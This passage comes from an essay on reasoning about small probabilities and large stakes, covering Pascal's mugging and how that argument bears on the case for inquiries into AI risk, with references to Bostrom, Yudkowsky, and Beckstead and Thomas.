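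The numbers are invented, but they include only a million deaths and no future generations. A critic who opposes the inquiry must argue that the credence should be far below 1 per cent, or that such inquiries do no good. The second claim is possible, since warnings can backfire, as Altman thought Yudkowsky's had.

In response to critics who call it irrational to act on such small chances, Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* (2022) that societies routinely act on risks of about one in a million, and that most people who work on AI safety think the danger is far greater than that. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100, and with practice even 1 in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at around one in a billion.

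### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying chances by stakes gives much stranger results when the stakes have no limit. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the money at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which makes the expected return 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

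Yudkowsky had named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) and explained why a low prior may be no protection. On one common view, hypotheses deserve higher priors if they can be stated briefly. But a brief statement can describe an enormous number. 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 is about 7.6 trillion, and a few more words can describe a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger can therefore increase his promise much faster than Pascal's credence in it falls.

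Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep the usual decision theory but point out that, for all Pascal knows, another possible mugger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish between extremely small probabilities, which can be a good reason to treat them as zero.

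In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both "reckless" and "timid" theories. Under a reckless theory, a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in the chance of winning it, so people should give up a certain benefit, however great, for a minute chance of something vastly better. A timid theory avoids this but allows people to turn down enormous possible gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

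Some arguments for working on AI safety resemble the mugger's. If a trillion trillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them is worth a billion lives on average. A defender can answer any doubt about the chance by imagining a larger future. Anyone who relies on this reasoning has to defend a reckless theory first, but the case for the inquiry doesn't depend on such a theory.

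The calculation depends on having a reason for the 1 per cent. The mugger reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible, which makes it awkward to name a very low number. People who have hardly thought about a warning may say 1 per cent because anything lower sounds arrogant. If that is a reader's only reason, she should look at the record of similar warnings and at the signals before she does the calculation.
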